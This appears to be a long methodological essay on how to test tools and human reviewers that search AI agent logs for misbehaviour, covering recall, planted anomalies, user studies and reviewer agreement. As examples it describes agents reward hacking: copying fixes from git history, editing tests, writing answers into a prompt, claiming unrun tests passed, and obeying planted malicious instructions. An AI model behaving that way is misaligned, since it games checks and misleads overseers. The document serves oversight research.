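A rule can only match misbehaviour that its writer knows about. For Commit0, the rule describes an exploit that the team had discovered with Hodoscope. For IQuest, the paper defines a hit as the class of actions "surfaced by Hodoscope" and confirmed as the known issue. On these two logs, the test therefore measures how early the reading order places misbehaviour that the map had already made visible. Misbehaviour that the map hides is not ranked, because no rule describes it. ImpossibleBench is a fairer test in this respect, because the benchmark's makers had found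 the edits to tests by reading transcripts.

Zhong and colleagues describe their rules as conservative, since a reviewer might recognise subtler misbehaviour earlier in the list. This holds for ImpossibleBench, where no edit to a test is legitimate. The git rules can also overcount misbehaviour, because they include a `git log` that an agent ran for an innocent reason.

Other rule-based keys have similar gaps. *TraceDance* (2026) builds benchmarks from records of real agent use. It used language models to extract possibly undesirable behaviour from 20,000 sessions, then kept 28 recurring kinds that could be located from recorded events. One is claiming that tests passed without running them, which is easy to check in a log. Copying a repair from a project's history would be harder to include, because the log may not show whether the task allowed it.

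The search was also confined to the group known to contain the misbehaviour. An analyst who opens the Commit0 log has 15 models to choose from. If she reads each model's top suggestion in random order, she reaches MiniMax-M2.5's after 8 actions on average, not 1. Reading actions at random would also take longer, about 113 actions on average to reach a match, because MiniMax-M2.5's 163 matches are spread among 18,503 actions from all the models. Both averages ignore copying by the other models, which would lower them. Confining the search therefore makes the absolute ranks look too good, but it doesn't clearly exaggerate the ratio between them.

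### Whether recall is a fair demand

Rank to first hit can't show how much an analyst missed either, because nothing further down the list affects it.

Hodoscope proposes candidates for a person to review and doesn't label anything as safe or unsafe, so Zhong and colleagues don't evaluate it "as a classifier with precision and recall". They care instead about how quickly a list leads the reviewer to a confirmed issue.

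This answer is convincing for precision, because a false lead takes up a minute of the analyst's time and she expects some. It is less convincing for recall, because someone searching for unknown misbehaviour will want to know how much the search tends to miss, whether or not the tool is a classifier.

Researchers can measure the recall of a discovery method by counting kinds of behaviour instead of single actions. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of language-model agents that read trajectories and list behaviour patterns without starting from fixed categories. On six collections of trajectories, the lists included 73% to 91% of the failure modes that human annotators had identified. The same comparison would work for analysts using Hodoscope, though imperfectly, because human lists are incomplete too, and the agents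 found patterns missing from them.

### Planted anomalies

Researchers who plant the misbehaviour themselves know where every planted case is and can calculate recall directly. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) gives a simple example from sensor data, using a recording of a person with a limp walking on a plate that measures force. The recording shows only the right foot, which had a nearly normal step. The researchers replaced one randomly chosen step with a step from the weaker left foot. The altered recording has exactly one correct answer and looks like a natural recording of someone who had a sudden spasm.

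Accounting offers a larger example, with a problem much like that of agent logs. A company's ledger can contain hundreds of thousands of entries, an auditor can read only a few, and hardly anyone labels the genuine misstatements. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, took the ledgers of four real companies and altered 1.5% of the postings in their main experiment. They used five types of alteration:

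- an extreme amount
- an extreme payment period
- an account that appears nowhere else in the ledger
- a contra account (the account on the other side of the posting) that appears nowhere else
- a pair of accounts that never occur together

All the other fields of an altered posting stay real. Nine unsupervised detectors then ranked the postings, and the researchers examined the first 100.

On the largest ledger, three of the detectors put 98 planted anomalies among their first 100 postings on average, but at least 95.8 of the 98 were the same type, postings to an account that appears nowhere else. Their rank to first hit would be 1 or close to it, so by that measure they would look almost perfect. Yet an auditor reading their lists would learn about one kind of risk and hardly anything about the other four. A nearest-neighbour detector, which scores a posting by its distance from similar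 ones, found only 34 anomalies, but they covered at least two types.

Gronewald and colleagues therefore calculated a separate first-hit rank for each type of anomaly, using a synthetic ledger with eight types, created by a separate generator. The nearest-neighbour detector found the most anomalies in the first 1,000 entries, but the first payment it found with a reference to an unrelated transaction was at rank 4,641. Two simpler detectors found far fewer anomalies in the first 1,000 entries, but both had found at least one of each type by rank 1,386.

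Zhong and colleagues could easily do the same in Hodoscope's test. On ImpossibleBench, the rule covers only edits to tests. If they planted a few examples of special-case code and hidden variables, they could rank those too without a rule.

### Why planted cases may be too easy

Gronewald and colleagues planted some anomalies by replacing a posting's real account with a new identifier that appeared nowhere else. These were easy to find because the encoding gave every account its own column, so the altered posting was the only one in its column. The researchers made almost the same change to contra accounts, but those changes were harder to find because the encoding recorded contra accounts mainly by frequency. None of the nine detectors found more than 15% of the altered contra accounts on any of the four company ledgers.

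Hodoscope's summaries would have a similar effect. Recall would probably be high if a researcher planted edits to test files, which the summaries mention, and low if the researcher planted downloads from an unapproved server, because the summaries omit the server's name.

Planted cases can also look artificial. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) discusses faults that researchers insert into software to test bug-finding tools. The inserted code may have obviously machine-generated variable names or may not fit the surrounding code. Developers can then tune their tools to find inserted faults without getting better at finding real ones.

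The process that generates the data can also favour some detectors. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data* (2020) warns that a detector has an advantage if it uses the same statistical model that produced the test data. *ADBench* (2022), a large benchmark of anomaly detectors, fits a model to normal data from real datasets and then changes it to produce particular types of anomaly. This keeps some of the complexity that fully invented data lack, but the researchers still have to define each type. With agent logs, if one language model writes the planted misbehaviour and a similar model summarises it, the summaries might be unusually uniform and form a neater cluster than those of real misbehaviour would.

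*AgentDrift* (2026) gives some idea of how large these effects can be. It is a collection of agent trajectories, in some of which the agent followed malicious instructions planted in its input. To check that the collection wasn't trivial, its makers trained a deliberately crude detector on six surface features of each trajectory, with no information about the order of events or the meaning of the text. These are the shares that it flagged:

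| Kind of trajectory | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Agent followed the planted instructions fully | 88% |
| Agent followed them after a delay | 23% |
| Agent followed them in part | 8% |
| Harmless | 10.5% |

This detector flagged partial hijacks no more often than harmless runs, but it would look good on a benchmark with only full hijacks. Partial hijacks may be more realistic, because real agents that misbehave will often do most of the task properly.

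Genuine anomalies already in the data cause a different error. Gronewald and colleagues had to count every unaltered posting as normal, so a detector that found a real misstatement would have lost points. Similarly, an analyst who ignored the planted cases in an agent log and found something worse would get a lower score.

Planted cases are still useful if researchers report recall separately for each kind of case. If a researcher plants 20 copied repairs in 20 different runs and an analyst finds 15, the estimated recall is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. This estimate applies only to copied repairs like the planted ones, but none of Hodoscope's ranks can provide even this limited estimate of recall.

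ImpossibleBench suggests a way to avoid artificial behaviour. It plants an opportunity to cheat and leaves the agent to decide what to do with it. Any cheating is therefore the agent's own, but researchers don't know in advance where it will occur or what form it will take.

### Simulated analysts

Tests with planted cases still don't establish whether a person would recognise what the display shows. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015) point out in *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* that the miss rate of the whole system combines the detector's misses with the analyst's. If a display brings up 80% of the misbehaviour and the analyst recognises 70% of the misbehaviour she sees, she finds only 56% of the total.

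Siddiqui and colleagues built an artificial analyst to compare ways of explaining anomalies. They trained a program on labelled data to classify a case as anomalous or normal from only some of its features. They then revealed the features one at a time, in the order an explanation recommended, until the program's confidence was high. A better explanation needs fewer features. This makes effort easy to measure, but the artificial analyst has to be trained on correct labels, which agent logs lack.

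Gronewald and colleagues tested retraining a detector on the verdicts of a simulated auditor, which always gave the correct label. The auditor reviewed 25 entries in each of four rounds, and the detector could re-rank the remaining entries after each round. On the synthetic ledger, retraining raised the number of anomalies found in 100 reviews from 40.0 to 68.3, but the number of anomaly types found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight. Retraining without the auditor's labels found just as many types, so the labels mostly helped the detector find more anomalies of the types it was already finding.

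This supports the concern that feedback narrows a search, at least for this detector and ledger. The averages come from only three runs. The simulated auditor also never made a mistake. A real auditor who sometimes labelled an anomaly as normal could push the detector away from that type of anomaly altogether.

Li and Nakahara (2026), in *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent*, simulate a fallible analyst. In their testbed, a program proposes charts of factory data, and the analyst accepts, rejects or changes each one. The data cover 1,567 production runs at a semiconductor plant, 104 of which failed. The goal is to choose a few sensors whose readings distinguish the failed runs from the rest. Nobody knows the true causes of the failures, so the answer key is eight sensors that a separate statistical analysis selected.

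The researchers set three properties of the analyst: how many of the eight sensors it knows, how readily it accepts proposals, and how often it tries something else. They ran 4,980 sessions in under three minutes, then calculated several measures from the logs alone. As they made the analyst more willing to accept proposals, the measured rate of accepting bad ones rose from 0 to 1, and the rate of rejecting good ones fell from 1 to 0. When the program kept the analyst's judgements between sessions, the number of corrections needed to reach a fixed standard fell from 2.18 in the first session to 0.70 in the fifth. When the program did not keep them, the number rose from 1.95 to 2.47.

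Li and Nakahara chose the analyst's properties themselves and didn't fit them to human data, so these numbers don't show that analysts and programs work well together. As they write, "We test the measures, not people". The analyst and program together outperformed either alone in 34.7% of the settings, and in all of those the analyst knew at most two of the eight sensors. When Li and Nakahara changed how they weighted the quality of a chart, the share rose to 67%.

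If researchers know how often a simulated analyst errs, they can use the testbed as a calibration check to find out whether a measure detects the errors. Hodoscope's rank to first hit would fail this check because a rule decides what counts as a hit. The rank on IQuest would be 3 whether the analyst recognised every copied repair or none.

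## Studies of people using the displays

To test whether a real person would recognise misbehaviour on a display, researchers need participants who didn't build it and an independent answer key to score them against. Rules and simulated analysts can't replace those participants. Zhong and colleagues did all of Hodoscope's reviewing themselves, so the evidence has to come from studies of other displays. Most of those studies had outside participants, but few scored what the participants found.

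### Predicting before looking

The US Army developed After-Action Review in the 1970s as a procedure for assessing people's decisions. A team at Oregon State University adapted it into AAR/AI, for people who know a subject well but don't know much about AI. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues built AAR/AI into a display for an agent that had learned a strategy game by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error with rewards. Every 30 seconds, for up to 40 rounds, the agent chooses which troops to buy and which of two lanes to send them down.

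The reviewer answers written questions in a fixed order:

1. Before watching a decision, she predicts what the agent will do.
2. She watches the replay and describes what it did, including anything good, bad or interesting.
3. She suggests why it did that.
4. She opens a tree of the moves the agent considered and the results it expected, then records any fault in its reasoning and what she would change.

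Predicting first matters because most actions seem sensible once someone has seen them and thought of a reason. A reviewer can't adjust a written prediction to fit. In the paper's example, a user called Jane expects the agent to defend the bottom lane, where its opponent has just bought nine marines, but the agent buys troops for the top lane. Jane needs no label to notice this because she is comparing the agent's action with her own prediction. In the tree for the next decision, she finds two purchases that differ by one marine, the weakest unit, but whose predicted chances of winning are 98.7% and 0.5%.

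The same questions could help with the two-digit-years trajectory. After the failed test, a reviewer might predict that the agent will look for the code that handles years, and be surprised when it opens a later change that contains the repair. But the questions only draw on what the reviewer already knows, so a reviewer who considers reading the history a normal part of debugging might have predicted that step.

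Jane is fictional, and Tabatabai and colleagues report no trial of the new display. They cite earlier studies in which real participants answered similar questions with a simpler prototype, and say the process helped people understand the agent and find more bugs. In those studies, the researchers had picked out decisions they knew had problems, whereas an analyst with 8,000 actions has to find the bad decision first. The new display adds a timeline to help with that search, and the timeline is the part that most needs testing.

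### Studies that asked for opinions

In *AdaLens*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a display that draws an agent's data analysis as a storyline, showing the findings in order with a thread for each column of data. Twelve students took a 15-minute tutorial and then spent 15 minutes on set tasks. Nine finished the tasks from the written instructions alone, and three needed help. The students gave the display an average score of 87.08 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, which counts as excellent.

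This scale has ten statements on matters such as whether the system is easy to use or needlessly complex. It doesn't measure whether users reached the right conclusion. A version of AdaLens that hid every failed step might score even higher, because it would be simpler.

All 12 students also thought AdaLens would support long analyses better than chat alone, but nobody used a chat interface in the study, so they were comparing it with their memories of other tools. One said, "I could immediately tell whether its direction had gone off track." That is only the student's impression, because Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether participants noticed when an analysis went wrong.

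Suh and colleagues compared Atlas with an ordinary workspace that had a chat panel and a file viewer. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on their own research questions, one in Atlas and one in the ordinary workspace, for about 20 minutes each. The median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. Median workload, on a scale from 0 to 20, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without it.

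Atlas probably got better ratings because of how it arranges the information, since the ordinary workspace contained the full transcript and participants could ask the agent for summaries. But some participants found the two interfaces about equally useful for judging whether the findings addressed the research goal, which is closer to the judgement an analyst has to make. Suh and colleagues say their study doesn't establish that Atlas makes verification more accurate.

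*XAgen* (2025) also relies on ratings. Participants compared its display of multi-agent workflows with raw logs plus AgentOps, an existing monitoring tool. They liked the log visualisation best of XAgen's three main features. They gave the lowest ratings to the feature for correcting the workflow, partly because 20 minutes was too short to use it fully.

The study of AGDebugger in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) comes closer to what an analyst does. Six participants summarised the errors in two failed runs, using the full tool for one and a reduced version for the other. Because both runs had failed, the study couldn't test whether participants would suspect a run that appeared to succeed, or wrongly flag an agent that had behaved properly.

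### Studies that scored people's answers

Jyu and colleagues asked five participants to search a set of 25 trajectories for one with a stated feature, using either Graphectory Viewer or a command-line viewer. Each task had a definite answer. One was to find a command repeated at least 20 times, and another was to find an output longer than 20,000 characters. A short script could do both. Because every task specified the feature to look for, the study did not test whether the display helps analysts find misbehaviour they cannot describe in advance.

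*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a branching tree. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about extracts from real coding sessions. The questions covered what the agent did, where an error occurred and what caused it. Each participant saw five extracts in VibeTrace and five as ordinary terminal output. They answered 95% of the questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with terminal output, and took 44 seconds per question with VibeTrace instead of 100.

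This is good evidence that the tree helps people answer questions about a run. But people who are asked what caused an error already know that there was one, and the options in a multiple-choice question include the right answer. The errors in the paper's worked example are also easy to mark automatically: a search tool's rate limit, a shell command that was too long and an invalid tool call. VibeTrace shows all three in red. An agent that copies a repair with `git show` gets no error message, so VibeTrace would not show the copying in red.

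Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, gave a similar quiz to eight participants. Each answered 14 or 15 questions about one run in AgentGUI and about as many about another run in the agent's standard dashboard. The quiz included guidance on where to find the relevant information. Participants got 93% right with AgentGUI, taking 90 seconds per question, and 80% right with the dashboard, taking 145 seconds. Leaving out one dashboard score of 50% would raise the dashboard average to about 84%.

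One of the runs in this quiz contained real misbehaviour. The agent's task was to improve a prompt for answering medical questions, and it wrote the answers to the practice questions into the prompt, which its instructions forbade. It scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the test. In another run of the same task, the agent noticed it was doing this and rewrote the prompt. Four participants read each run, two per interface. The quiz asked about the agent's activity, timing, files, commands and debugging, and Zhao and colleagues report no score for whether participants noticed the cheating. They could have run a small detection test by first asking each participant whether the agent had done anything wrong.

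Even factual questions need a careful answer key. After the quiz, Zhao and colleagues dropped one question because it had no correct answer and accepted additional answers to two others. Questions about whether an agent behaved acceptably will probably need more corrections.

### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

The most relevant research on accuracy is *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which is about an agent that browses the web. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

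Participants first used Magentic-UI, an existing interface that lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three of the participants noticed this, but none of them then got the right answer.

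In the second study, participants used three kinds of summary to judge whether the answers from finished runs were correct. These were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a citation summary that explained the answer in text with links to screenshots, and a specification that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Judged correctly when the agent was wrong | Judged correctly when the agent was right |
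|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Citation | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | 65% | 100% |

With the flowchart, participants misjudged about 14 of 23 wrong answers. The flowchart would have appeared to work very well in a study that used only successful runs, because a reviewer who accepts every answer in such a study is right every time. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. Every step of the two-digit-years trajectory also seems reasonable, so a display that draws the steps neatly could make an analyst less suspicious of that trajectory.

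The comparison between kinds of summary is rough because each kind had different tasks and the researchers made the summaries by hand. During the study, the researchers also found that "insufficient information" was a valid answer for some tasks, and they had to decide which ones before analysing the results.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the specification. They report its effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation. Participants found errors faster (−0.65), but their accuracy barely improved (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). Twelve participants are too few to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, the extra confidence is worrying because an analyst who feels sure a run is fine has no reason to look at it again.

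### Two teachers and 21 anomalies

Unlike these studies, *Walking through Discussions* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) asked people to search freely for several hidden problems and then scored them against a list. The researchers built a phone display that transcribes classroom group discussions and shows a teacher which groups have gone quiet, drifted off the topic or left the talking to a few students.

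In a study by Sun and colleagues, two teachers tried the system in live classes. For comparison, each also looked for problems in the other's class with a system that let them choose which group to listen to but gave no analysis. Sun and colleagues counted a detection if the teacher named the right group and type of problem within a one-minute window around the marked time.

| | First class, 10 anomalies | Second class, 11 anomalies |
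|---|---|---|
| With the display | Teacher A found 8 | Teacher B found 9 |
| Without the display | Teacher B found 3 | Teacher A found 4 |

In total, the teachers found 17 of 21 anomalies with the display and 7 of 21 without it.

Sun and colleagues call the answer key "expert-annotated" but don't name the annotators, so it is hard to assess. Both teachers belonged to a group of five experts who had worked with the team for three months before it designed the display, and one of them, a professor of visualisation, was not independent of the study. If members of this group also made the key, the teachers may have been scored partly on agreement with themselves or their colleagues. The key's five categories (topic drift, missing viewpoints, stagnation, unbalanced participation and weak interaction) are also what the display was built to show. If a group of agents calmly agreed on a false claim,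 the problem would probably not appear in either the key or the display.

Sun and colleagues don't report false alarms, so it is hard to judge how well the teachers detected anomalies. The first class had four groups, five types of anomaly and about 25 minutes of discussion, so a teacher who marked every type for every group once a minute would find all ten anomalies by making about 500 marks.

Without the display, the teachers caught about as many anomalies as they would be expected to hear. A teacher who listens to one of four groups at a time hears a quarter of the discussion, so she would catch about 2.5 of 10 anomalies even if she recognised every one she heard. With three groups, as in the second class, she would catch about 3.7 of 11. The teachers caught three and four respectively. This suggests that the display mainly helped them cover more of the class, not necessarily judge it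 better. Coverage is also a problem with agent logs, but noticing a silent group is easier than recognising a copied repair.

Both teachers did better with the display, but this would happen by chance a quarter of the time even if the display made no difference. The size of the gap makes chance a less likely explanation for these two classes. But with only two participants, even 21 anomalies can't show how much other teachers would benefit. Each teacher also used the display in their own live class and the comparison system on a recording of someone else's class, so being in the room may have helped.

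### What ratings, comments and speed establish

Ratings help predict whether people will use a display, but they are a poor guide to how well it supports checking. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants ranked the full Magentic-UI record last for overall preference. Those who also ranked the interfaces by how well they supported checking an answer put the full record first on average. That ranking was also an opinion and might not match their accuracy.

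Comments from people thinking aloud can explain their mistakes. In this study, the comments showed that participants accepted wrong answers because the process behind those answers looked reasonable. But people's accounts of how carefully they checked are unreliable. Several participants believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed information.

A study has to measure both how quickly analysts review actions and what share of the misbehaviour they recognise. Suppose a display lets an analyst review twice as many actions per hour, but the share of misbehaviour she recognises falls from 80% to 30%. In the time she used to see ten cases and recognise eight, she now sees 20 and recognises six. If she still recognised 80%, she would catch 16.

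### A test of detection accuracy

In a better study, researchers would give participants logs they had never seen and ask them to report anything the benchmark's maintainers should know about. The researchers wouldn't tell them what kind of misbehaviour to look for, how many cases there were, or whether a particular log had any.

Some logs would contain hidden cases that researchers had confirmed without the display. A benchmark repair like Commit0's is a good source, because logs from before the repair contain copying and logs from after it can serve as clean controls. Researchers would need unpublished flaws, since many participants will have heard of the git exploit. They should also include cases that the display is likely to hide, such as a download from an unapproved server or a single bad run, and report recall separately for each kind.

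Researchers should compare the display with a searchable plain text viewer that contains the same runs and shows which group each run belongs to. Otherwise, people using the display could do better just because they had more information. Each participant would use both interfaces, on different logs, and the researchers would vary the order of the interfaces and which logs go with each. Both interfaces would have the same time limit, and the researchers would separately report the time needed to prepare the display.

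A study needs to include clean logs because the detection rate doesn't account for false alarms. Suppose participants raise an alarm on 70% of the bad logs and 40% of the clean ones with the display, and on 50% and 10% with the text viewer. If one log in ten is bad, 16% of the alarms raised with the display are correct, compared with 36% with the text viewer. An analyst might accept a larger share of false alarms to catch more misbehaviour, but she should know about it.

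The software should also record which actions each participant opens. Researchers could then tell whether she missed misbehaviour because the display never led her to it or because she opened it and didn't recognise it. A better map won't fix the second problem.

Such a study would have to be much larger than the existing ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of bad logs caught, researchers would need about 90 reviews of bad logs per interface. If each participant reviews two bad logs with each interface, that means about 45 people. The true number could be higher, because this calculation assumes the reviews are independent and they aren't fully so. The study would also need a variety of logs, because having 45 people review the same two would show little about any others.

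A "clean" log could still contain misbehaviour that the researchers didn't check for. If a participant reports something unexpected in a clean log, someone who doesn't know which interface she used would have to investigate it.

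## Checking analysts' verdicts when they serve as labels

When a participant in a detection study reports something unexpected, the person who investigates has to decide whether it was misbehaviour, and that decision can be wrong too. Researchers can compare people's verdicts, but they also need evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

### The case for trusting the analyst

Zhong and colleagues hold that human supervision is the most reliable ground truth available for new kinds of reward hacking. Their paper calls humans "the most reliable judge at the moment". The argument goes roughly like this:

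1. Rules and LLM judges may miss any kind of misbehaviour that nobody has described to them.
2. Nobody has yet described a new kind of reward hacking.
3. A person who reads the relevant actions can recognise that they break the task's intent, even without a description.
4. A person's verdict on new misbehaviour is therefore more reliable than an automated one.
5. Nothing more reliable is available, so the person's verdict can serve as ground truth.

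Even if an analyst is the best available judge, her verdicts may often be wrong. Suppose an LLM judge recognises 30% of the new misbehaviour in a log and an analyst recognises 60%. Labels based on her verdicts would mark the other 40% as acceptable, so a detector that found those cases would be penalised for false alarms.

The claim that people can recognise new misbehaviour also needs more evidence. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study of web agents, participants who used a flowchart misjudged most of the wrong answers.

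Part of the argument is right. A verdict such as "this agent cheated by copying the repair" combines a claim about what happened with a claim about what the task allowed. People can set the rules of a task, so if a benchmark's maintainers say that agents may not read later changes, then reading them is not allowed. But whether the agent used a later change is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's ruling. An analyst who isn't a maintainer can be wrong about both what the agent did and what the task allowed.

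### Agreement between reviewers

A common check is to have a second person label the same actions independently. Suppose two reviewers each read 1,000 actions and flag 20 of them, and 10 of the flagged actions are the same:

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer flags** | 10 | 10 |
| **First reviewer passes** | 10 | 970 |

The two analysts give the same verdict on 980 of the 1,000 actions, so their raw agreement is 98%. But they agree on only 10 of the 30 actions that either of them flagged. Most of their agreement is on routine actions that almost anyone would pass.

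Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each reviewer had flagged the same number of actions at random. The probability that both would flag an action is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and the probability that both would pass it is 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, so $p_e$ is their sum, 0.9608. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49, which is roughly halfway between chance agreement (0) and perfect agreement (1).

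If the second reviewer had passed all 1,000 actions without reading them, the two would differ only on the first reviewer's 20 flags, so raw agreement would still be 98%, but kappa would be 0.

The kappa estimate of 0.49 rests on only 30 flagged actions, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7. Kappa also depends on how common flags are. If each reviewer had flagged 500 of the 1,000 actions, with 490 in common, they would still have disagreed on 20 actions, but kappa would have been 0.96. A kappa from a sample that is half misbehaviour is therefore a poor guide to how well reviewers would agree on an ordinary log.

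### Agreement on a wrong answer

Kappa measures how much reviewers agree with each other, so it can be high even when they make the same mistakes. Suppose agents misbehave 50 times in a log, copying a repair from the git history 40 times and rewriting a test 10 times. Two experienced programmers review the log. Both consider reading the history routine and don't know that this history contains the answers, so they flag only the 10 test rewrites. Their kappa is 1, but they have found only 20% of the misbehaviour. A third programmer with the same background would probably make the same mistake.

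Disagreement is more informative than agreement because when two reviewers give opposite verdicts on an action that has a correct answer, one of them is wrong. So the reviewers who disagreed on 20 of 1,000 actions made at least 20 mistakes between them.

Reviewers can also agree because they apply the same rule. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) labelled runs of two multi-agent systems. One system answers questions about the stock market, and the other researches and writes documents. For each prompt, an expert annotator defined the path the agents should take. A script then labelled a run as anomalous if the run left that path, called any agent or tool more than once, or recorded an error. Two annotators labelled the runs, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.976 for the stock-market system and 0.806 for the other.

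The script probably produced much of this agreement. Of the 2,921 anomalous stock-market runs, 1,484 contained a repeated call, so the script would have labelled them anomalous whatever paths the annotators had defined. (The paper gives a total of 4,275 runs for this system, but its counts of normal and anomalous runs add up to 4,725.)

High agreement between annotators also doesn't show that the rule is right. In the two-digit-years trajectory, the agent runs the tests before and after its edit. Under this rule, that repeated call would make the run anomalous, but an honest agent that tested its work the same way would get the same label. Both annotators would agree on both runs, even though the label would have nothing to do with copying.

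The rule also affects what a detector's score means. The best detector reached 98% accuracy on the stock-market runs. Its most influential features included the number of tool calls, the number of steps and the number of different steps, which together nearly reveal whether a call was repeated, so the detector may largely have relearned the rule. It missed 13 of 438 anomalies. These tended to be short runs that left the expected path without a repeated call or an error, so their labels depended entirely on an expert's view of the right path.

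Pathak and colleagues say their best detectors outperform the agreement between annotators, and conclude that the remaining errors probably occur on runs where even people disagree. But they compare the detectors' accuracy with kappa, which is on a different scale. If both annotators called about 62% of the stock-market runs anomalous, a kappa of 0.976 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 99%, slightly higher than the detector's accuracy.

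### One behaviour with two names

Reviewers who notice the same problem may appear to disagree because they describe it differently. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors groups of agents and normally sorts anomalies into a fixed list of categories, such as bias, hallucination and several kinds of attack. In one experiment, a language model named each anomaly freely so that it could describe failures missing from the list.

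They had no reference answers to check these names against, so they reviewed the names by hand. The names were relevant but inconsistent, with similar cases of bias appearing as both "Inconsistent Context Interpretation" and "Contextual Ambiguity Anomaly".

A model wrote those names, but analysts who type their own notes could easily give the same behaviour different names too. One might write "reads future changes" and another "uses leaked fix". If a program compares the notes word for word, it will count a disagreement where there is none. It could also split 30 cases of copying into groups of 18 and 12, making the problem look smaller than it is.

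Solomon and colleagues suggest clustering or standardising the names afterwards. A fixed list of names makes this unnecessary, but the labels chosen from it can be consistently wrong. With the fixed list, their classifier tended to label attacks as hallucinations. Analysts could record both a category from a shared list and a description in their own words, then add a category when several descriptions fit none of the existing ones.

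### When no result can count against the display

Suppose an analyst reads the actions that a display highlights, and her verdicts on those actions are the only measure of how well the display works. There are three possible outcomes:

- She decides that a highlighted cluster is misbehaviour, so the display has made a discovery.
- She decides that the cluster is harmless, so the display has correctly shown a difference between groups that happens to be acceptable.
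- The misbehaviour is somewhere the display doesn't lead her, so she never sees it and nobody records a failure.

The reasoning is circular because none of these outcomes can count as evidence against the display. This may not matter if analysts only use the display to choose what to read, but a claim that it works well requires a test it could fail. The repair of Commit0 was such a test, because the scores might have stayed the same.

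The circularity is worse when a system retrains on the analyst's labels, because a score based on those labels mostly measures how well the detector has learned to reproduce her verdicts.

One remedy is to use reviewers who haven't seen the display. Dubois and colleagues recommend that reviewers not know what the program flagged or what result the researcher expects, and that researchers who check their own programs put the cases in random order. With a display, someone could mix 50 actions from the red areas with 50 from elsewhere and show reviewers each action as plain text, with the steps before and after it.

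Suppose the original analyst called 30 of the 50 red-area actions misbehaviour, and the new reviewers agree with only 12 of those verdicts. The other 18 may have come from real evidence, such as the same command appearing in 70 runs, or from the suggestion that red means trouble. A second set of reviewers could be told about the 70 runs but not shown the colours. If they agree with the original analyst, the evidence probably persuaded her rather than the colour.

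Solomon and colleagues used a less independent check. They asked experts to rate the system's explanations of anomalies, and gave each expert the log extract, the explanation and the correct label together. These ratings can show whether an explanation is clear and complete, but not whether the expert would have reached the same verdict alone.

Another remedy is to test a rule on held-out logs, which the analyst didn't use to develop it. These should come from different tasks, or at least different runs, because actions from the same run resemble each other. This shows whether the rule works elsewhere, but if the same analyst also labels the held-out logs, any gap in her knowledge will affect those labels too.

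Checking a verdict against outside consequences depends least on opinion. A maintainer can repair a benchmark and run it again, as happened with Commit0. An analyst can compare the agent's edit with the maintainers' later change. If the two match down to the comments and variable names, the agent probably copied, even if its `git show` command looked harmless.

### Estimating what the analyst missed

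None of these checks measures how much misbehaviour remains among the actions that nobody flagged. Someone has to read a random sample of those actions to estimate it. Dubois and colleagues recommend the same for automated scanners that report only what they detect.

Let *F* be the number of confirmed cases among the flagged actions and *U* the number of unflagged actions. If reviewers read *n* unflagged actions chosen at random and find *x* cases, the estimates are

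$$\text{missed} \approx U \cdot \frac{x}{n} \qquad \text{recall} \approx \frac{F}{F + U \cdot x/n}$$

Suppose a log has 10,000 actions. The analyst flags 200, and independent reviewers confirm 150 of these. The reviewers then read 400 of the 9,800 unflagged actions and find four cases, or 1%. The estimated number of missed cases is 9,800 × 0.01 = 98, and the estimated recall is 150 / (150 + 98), or about 60%.

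Four cases are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged actions that are misbehaviour runs from about 0.27% to 2.5%, so the analyst may have missed between 27 and 249 cases, and her recall could be from 38% to 85%. If a sample four times as large also contained 1% misbehaviour, the range for her recall would narrow to about 49% to 73%. But reviewing even the smaller sample would take over five hours at 50 seconds per action.

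The estimate also assumes that the reviewers make no mistakes. If they recognise only 70% of the misbehaviour they read, the four cases represent about 5.7, and the estimated recall falls from 60% to 52%. False alarms can distort the estimate even more. Reviewers who wrongly flag one harmless action in a hundred would report about four cases in a sample of 400 even if the analyst had missed nothing. Someone else should therefore check each reported case against the full run.

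A broad search can make the reading more efficient. Dubois and colleagues give the example of first flagging all internet use to find agents that cheated by searching the web. For copied repairs, reviewers could read every unflagged action that touches the project's history or an installed library, then sample at random from the rest. They still need the random sample because the broad search covers only the kinds of copying they have thought of.

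### Rubrics and held-out cases

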